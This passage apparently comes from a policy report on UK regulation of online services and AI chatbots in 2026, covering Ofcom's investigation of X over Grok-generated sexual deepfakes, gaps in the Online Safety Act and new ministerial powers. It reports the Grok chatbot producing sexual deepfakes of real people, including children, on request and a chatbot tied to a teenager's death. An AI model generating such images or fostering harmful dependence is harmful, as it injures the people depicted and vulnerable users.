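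Ofcom began checking compliance before the deadline. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), opened on 9 September, concentrates on pornography and instant messaging services. By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two pornography services, which it did not name. Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked UK users.

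Ofcom has gone further on child sexual abuse material. On 16 November 2026, the government laid before Parliament a new Code that recommends technology for detecting abuse images nobody has previously identified (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). Such tools generally use a machine learning model to classify what a picture shows, so they can catch new images but can also mistake lawful ones for abuse. The measure applies only to content that users share publicly, and would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves it (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

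Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending this kind of detection to other harms, so a similar measure for new deepfakes of adults is unlikely to take effect before then. Both techniques also work only where people share images, and do not limit the AI tools that make the images. The Grok chatbot had exposed this gap earlier in 2026.

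## The Grok investigation, the limits of the Online Safety Act and new powers in 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI. People can use it as a standalone service or on the social network X, where it has its own account. At the start of 2026, reports spread that people were using Grok's X account to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

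Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns only the company's role as operator of the platform X. Ofcom set out to establish whether the company had properly assessed the risk of illegal content on X, taken proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, removed it quickly, and protected children from pornography. Ofcom could find against the company on any of these points without deciding whether xAI should have built Grok differently.

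In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it was collecting evidence through legally binding requests for information. X said it had taken measures to address the problem. Ofcom also said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act did not cover this. It was still questioning xAI and was considering whether to investigate the company's age checks for pornography.

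On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into both X and xAI. It is examining whether the companies handled personal data lawfully when they developed and ran Grok, and whether they had safeguards against harmful images. Data protection law applies whether or not users can share content with each other, so the ICO could investigate the developer where Ofcom could not. This partly filled the gap in Ofcom's powers, but the ICO's powers cover only the use of personal data, which is only part of what went wrong.

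On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, expecting the narrower case to move faster. It had found that accounts without a verified adult age could sometimes reach pornography that X was supposed to restrict. The fault arose only under specific conditions and had no direct link to the reports about Grok. X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom made no finding on X's duties to protect children and may return to them. In early December, almost eleven months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had not announced a provisional decision.

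### Which chatbots the Act covers

Ofcom knew about the limit before the Grok case. Its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) first explained how the Act applied to chatbots. Ofcom published the letter on 8 November after several distressing incidents. An American teenager had died after forming a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and users of a chatbot platform had created imitations of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British children who had died.

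The letter describes three ways in which the Act can cover a chatbot:

- Users can share what the chatbot produces with each other, for example in a group chat, or can make chatbots for other users to talk to. This makes it a user-to-user service.
- The chatbot searches more than one website or database, which makes it a search service.
- The chatbot can generate pornographic images, video or audio, so its provider must use highly effective age checks.

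Ofcom did not say explicitly in the letter that a chatbot with none of these features would be outside the Act. In April 2025, The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* quoted a campaigner, Burrows, who complained that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the duties on illegal content. An Ofcom official, Mark Bunting, told MLex that chatbots such as ChatGPT were a grey area and that Ofcom judged them case by case.

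On 18 December 2025, less than three weeks before Ofcom contacted X, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) finally stated which chatbots fall outside the Act. A chatbot is excluded if it does not connect users with each other, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

In February, Ofcom added that even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot produces. The duties on illegal content apply only to material that users share with each other or find through a search. It is therefore necessary to check both the service and the particular piece of content, as four cases show:

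| Case | Does the Act cover it? | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posts an illegal Grok image on X | Yes, as user-generated content | Assess the risk, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering such images, and remove them quickly |
| Someone makes an illegal but non-pornographic image in a one-to-one chat with the standalone app, without a web search or a way to share it there | No | Nothing under the Act |
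| A chatbot searches several websites to answer a question | Yes, for the content it finds | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and of content harmful to children |
| An image generator can produce pornography | Yes, as a pornography service | Use highly effective age checks |

The first two cases could involve the same image from the same AI model. Suppose a man asks Grok for a realistic picture of a colleague in her underwear. If he asks on X and Grok posts the picture in a public reply, X has duties to her and to everyone who might see it. But if he asks in the standalone app, Ofcom has no power to make xAI refuse the next request.

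The man may have committed a crime. Sharing such an image without consent was already illegal, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been illegal to create or request one without consent. But enforcing this is up to the police, who would have to learn about the picture and trace him. If he later posts it on a social network, that network's duties apply, but the picture may have spread by then.

In the third case, the Act can cover some of a chatbot's responses but not others in the same conversation. Ofcom gave the example of a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums. The Act covers those results. If the user then asks for a picture and the tool creates it without searching, the Act generally does not cover the picture.

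The Online Safety Act covers the fourth case, but only by requiring age checks, which keep children out but do not stop an adult from making a pornographic deepfake of a real person.

The Act is technology-neutral in that it treats a deepfake on a social network like any other image, but it only places duties on companies that run one of the types of service Parliament listed in 2023. Parliament was thinking mostly of content that one person publishes and another encounters, whereas a chatbot can make illegal content for one person on request. A provider could even leave the user-to-user category by removing its sharing features. Images would then spread less easily, but users could still save them and post them elsewhere.

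### Criticism of Ofcom's caution

Another complaint is that Ofcom makes too little use of the powers it already has, which changing the law would not settle. Several people who had helped to shape the Online Safety Act made this complaint at a House of Lords hearing on 3 November 2026, according to an uncorrected transcript of the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Ofcom had recently reported that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the duties to protect children began.

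Jeremy Wright, the responsible minister when the government first proposed the law, thought its structure was sound but that it "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Lorna Woods, an academic whose work influenced the Act, had expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions. She noted that Ofcom's Codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as removing illegal content and checking ages.

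The Online Safety Act requires platforms to prevent people from encountering the most serious illegal content. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft law, argued that this meant looking for such content before anyone complained. He said Ofcom had told the committee in writing that platforms had no such obligation.

If Collins is right, X should have been looking for illegal Grok images from the start, and removing them after complaints would not have been enough. Ofcom lists preventing people from encountering intimate image abuse among X's duties, so the dispute is about how much prevention requires. The law also limits when Ofcom can recommend scanning tools, though in the Code that Murray laid before Parliament two weeks after the hearing, Ofcom recommends them for detecting some new child abuse images.

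The witnesses had reasons to defend their own law, and Wright admitted that he was not its most impartial observer. He also said that online harms were multiplying, so an unchanged level of exposure did not prove that the Act had failed. Woods thought it was too early to judge because enforcement had only just begun. The Act should be fully in effect by mid-2027, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026).

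Ofcom had responded to criticism of its speed in February. Investigations typically take months, and Ofcom argued that a fair process would make its decisions "stick". The legal threshold for court orders to block a site is high, and Ofcom did not expect to seek them routinely because they affect free expression.

This is a good reason to take care over a final decision, but less so for leaving people unprotected in the meantime. Ofcom seems to have accepted part of this point by October. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to the Lords committee, acknowledged that the court process was not "particularly speedy". To get even an interim order, Ofcom needs about as much evidence as for a full one. Griffiths suggested several changes:

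- Ofcom could seek an interim order in an urgent case once it had grounds to suspect a breach.
- In urgent cases, Ofcom could itself require a provider to act while an investigation continued.
- Courts could restrict a service that had withdrawn from the UK but could easily return.
- Courts could restrict a service whose provider had not paid a fine.

The second change would have been the most useful in January. Ofcom might have been able to order X to restrict Grok's image tools within days, and decide later whether X had broken the law. Such a power would need strong safeguards, as Griffiths accepted, since Ofcom could be wrong about the breach.

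According to the letter, Ofcom had issued 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the companies were small and based overseas, where debts are harder to recover. Ofcom expects large companies to be more likely to pay, but the X case is not yet far enough along to test this.

### What Parliament changed

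The government told MPs in December 2025 that it would look at how to regulate chatbots. After the Grok case, it added a new power to a crime bill already going through Parliament. The Home Office and two other departments explained in their *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) that they did not want to wait for another suitable bill, but did not yet know which duties would work for chatbots. So they asked Parliament to let ministers write the rules later.

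The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April, less than four months after Ofcom first contacted X. Section 248 lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit the most serious listed offences. Ministers could give providers of AI services duties like those of social networks, including risk assessments, and let Ofcom demand information from providers and fine them. Ministers could also extend the rules to overseas services with links to the UK and exempt some kinds of AI service.

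The Act defines an AI service as an internet service that can generate AI content, regardless of how much of its content is AI-generated. The standalone Grok app would fit this definition even if users couldn't share anything on it. The new power depends on the use of AI, so Parliament has partly moved away from technology-neutral regulation. It did so because the neutral wording had left out some AI services.

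The power applies only to illegal content and crime, so ministers could not use it against a chatbot that made adults emotionally dependent on it but broke no law. It also puts no duties on companies until ministers draft regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. Ministers had until 31 December 2026 to lay a draft or report on their progress. Until regulations take effect, standalone chatbots that meet Ofcom's three conditions remain outside the Online Safety Act. The Codes that Murray laid on 16 November do not change this, because they set out measures for services that the Act already covers.

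On 18 March the House of Lords put pressure on ministers to go further by voting to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. RPC, a law firm, expected the government to oppose this because ministers preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons warned that chatbots would need tailored rules, which would complicate a law he already considered too prescriptive. The government agreed that chatbots needed tailored rules, which was one reason it wanted to consult before writing the duties.

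Other parts of the Crime and Policing Act deal more directly with deepfakes. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes a duty on user-to-user and search services to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours. A person who fails to comply with an Ofcom decision on such images can be criminally liable.

The Act also creates offences of making, possessing or supplying tools that generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. These apply to companies as well as individuals, so some of the toolmakers that were beyond Ofcom's powers can now be prosecuted. The offences target specialised tools, such as "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. It is less clear how they would apply to a general chatbot that sometimes produces such images.

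The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which became law on the same day, gives ministers a separate power to require providers of internet services to keep children off a service or feature, or to restrict how children use it, for example with time limits. The power is not limited to the Online Safety Act's three types of service, so the rules could cover chatbots. Ofcom must provide research and advice when ministers ask for it, as far as is reasonably practicable.

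The details here also depend on regulations. The Act gave ministers three months to publish a timetable and up to another year to lay the first rules. Lewis Silkin's *UK government commits to introducing social media restrictions for children* (2026) reported that ministers aimed to lay them by the end of 2026. The government announced its plans on 15 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced age restrictions*. It intends to stop social media companies from serving under-16s and to ban sexualised AI chatbots for under-18s.

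A third measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, was still before Parliament in June 2026. It would give Ofcom responsibilities for data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. The bill is about keeping such infrastructure secure and working, so it would not let Ofcom regulate what the models produce. That month, Ofcom did not include a general AI law among the measures it said it was preparing for, and Parliament was still adding to existing regulators' powers one problem at a time.

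### The 2026/27 strategy

Ofcom published its third AI strategy on 4 June 2026, five weeks after the two Acts became law. Its general approach had hardly changed. Ofcom kept its bias against intervention, and companies could still use AI without its approval, provided they were confident they could do so responsibly. Like the 2025 strategy, the new one does not mention the government's five AI principles.

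Ofcom is more open in this strategy than in earlier ones about the limits of its powers. It promised to use its existing powers to prevent harm "to the extent that we can", and to help the government make the new regulations workable. But it also described itself as the first national regulator to open a formal investigation into "X's Grok chatbot". This is misleading, because the investigation is into X, and Ofcom had explained in February that it could not investigate the standalone chatbot over illegal images.

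Existing telecoms law fitted a new AI risk much better. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software caused widespread concern. Ofcom wrote to communications providers about what the most capable AI models meant for their cyber security, after coordinating with the government's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre. Providers already had to identify and reduce security risks from any source, so Ofcom could act without a new law. The warning would also make it harder for a provider to argue that an AI-assisted attack was unforeseeable.

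Ofcom is separately studying how AI affects telecoms customers, and may change its rules if they do not adequately protect vulnerable people or those uncomfortable with AI tools. It planned to publish the findings in the second half of 2026.

An annex covers agentic AI across the sectors Ofcom regulates. Ofcom found that most uses were still prototypes, although six of the eleven examples it described were already live. The examples include agents that remove harmful posts, buy freight transport and set prices for video clips. A moderation agent could remove lawful posts on a large scale, and the company might be unable to explain why. Ofcom recognised that such systems could make decisions hard to contest, but the annex does not say which existing rules would apply to each example, so companies cannot learn from it what the law requires them to do.

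In broadcasting, Ofcom spoke to traditional studios and to production companies built around AI. Uncertainty over copyright, a lack of skills and fear of reputational damage were holding back adoption of AI, and synthetic media posed particular problems for live programmes. Ofcom raised the possibility of industry standards but proposed no new rules. It is also testing whether large language models can help it analyse news content. If it used the results in regulation, it would need to know how often the models were wrong, as with the AI translations of programmes people have complained about.

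Ofcom also planned to study AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, because it was concerned that they could encourage unhealthy relationships and dependence. A related project looks at how humanlike language affects people's trust in chatbots. Ministers could use their new powers to restrict children's access to companions or to give companion providers duties over illegal content. Neither power would help an adult who becomes dependent on a companion that produces nothing illegal.
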